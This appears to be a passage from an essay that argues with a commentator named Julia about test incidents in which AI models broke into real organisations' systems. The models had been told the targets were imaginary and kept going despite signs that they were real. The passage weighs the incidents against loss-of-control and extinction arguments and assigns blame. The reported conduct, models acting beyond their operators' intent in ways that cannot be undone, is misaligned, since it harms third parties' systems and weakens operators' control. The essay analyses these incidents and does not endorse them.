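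This was neither deliberate misuse nor a simple error of the kind Julia describes. The testers wanted the models to attack only imaginary targets, and nobody was trying to harm the organisations that owned the real ones. When a chatbot invents a precedent, the damage comes when a person relies on it. Here the models acted directly. They were competent enough to get into real systems but did not stop when there were signs that they should. A user can't deal with that by checking the answer afterwards, because by then the break-in has happened.

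The incidents are closer to loss of control, since the models did something their operators did not intend. But they meet only part of the definition, which also requires that the operators cannot reliably stop or correct the system. A model that does not try to hide what it is doing is easier to catch and switch off.

The incidents are further still from extinction. The models were carrying out tasks people had given them, and breaking into a few organisations' systems is very far from being able to kill everybody. To link the incidents to extinction, someone would have to argue that much more capable models will behave the same way, that they will have the means to do enormous damage, and that people will fail to stop them in time. The incidents give some support to the idea that models can behave this way, but very little to the rest.

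Julia is not known to have commented on the incidents. Judging from his general views, he would probably say that people set up the tests badly. They connected the models to the internet by mistake, told them that nothing around them was real, and asked them to attack. On this view, those people are to blame, as an instructor would be for giving a trainee a loaded gun and saying it was a prop.

That is a fair account of how the incidents began, and Anthropic's description supports it. Without the mistake, the models would not have reached any real system. But a trainee who noticed live ammunition and fired anyway would share some of the blame. The models had evidence that the systems were real, and a more cautious model could have stopped. Fixing the configuration would prevent the same accident, but it would not make the models more cautious when somebody makes a different mistake.

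Julia could insist that this lack of caution is also a human failing, because people trained the models. That would make the premise very hard to refute, since people make every machine and some person will always have done something that led to the harm. It would also make the premise much less reassuring, because an AI system that was badly trained could still kill a great many people, even if its developers were to blame.
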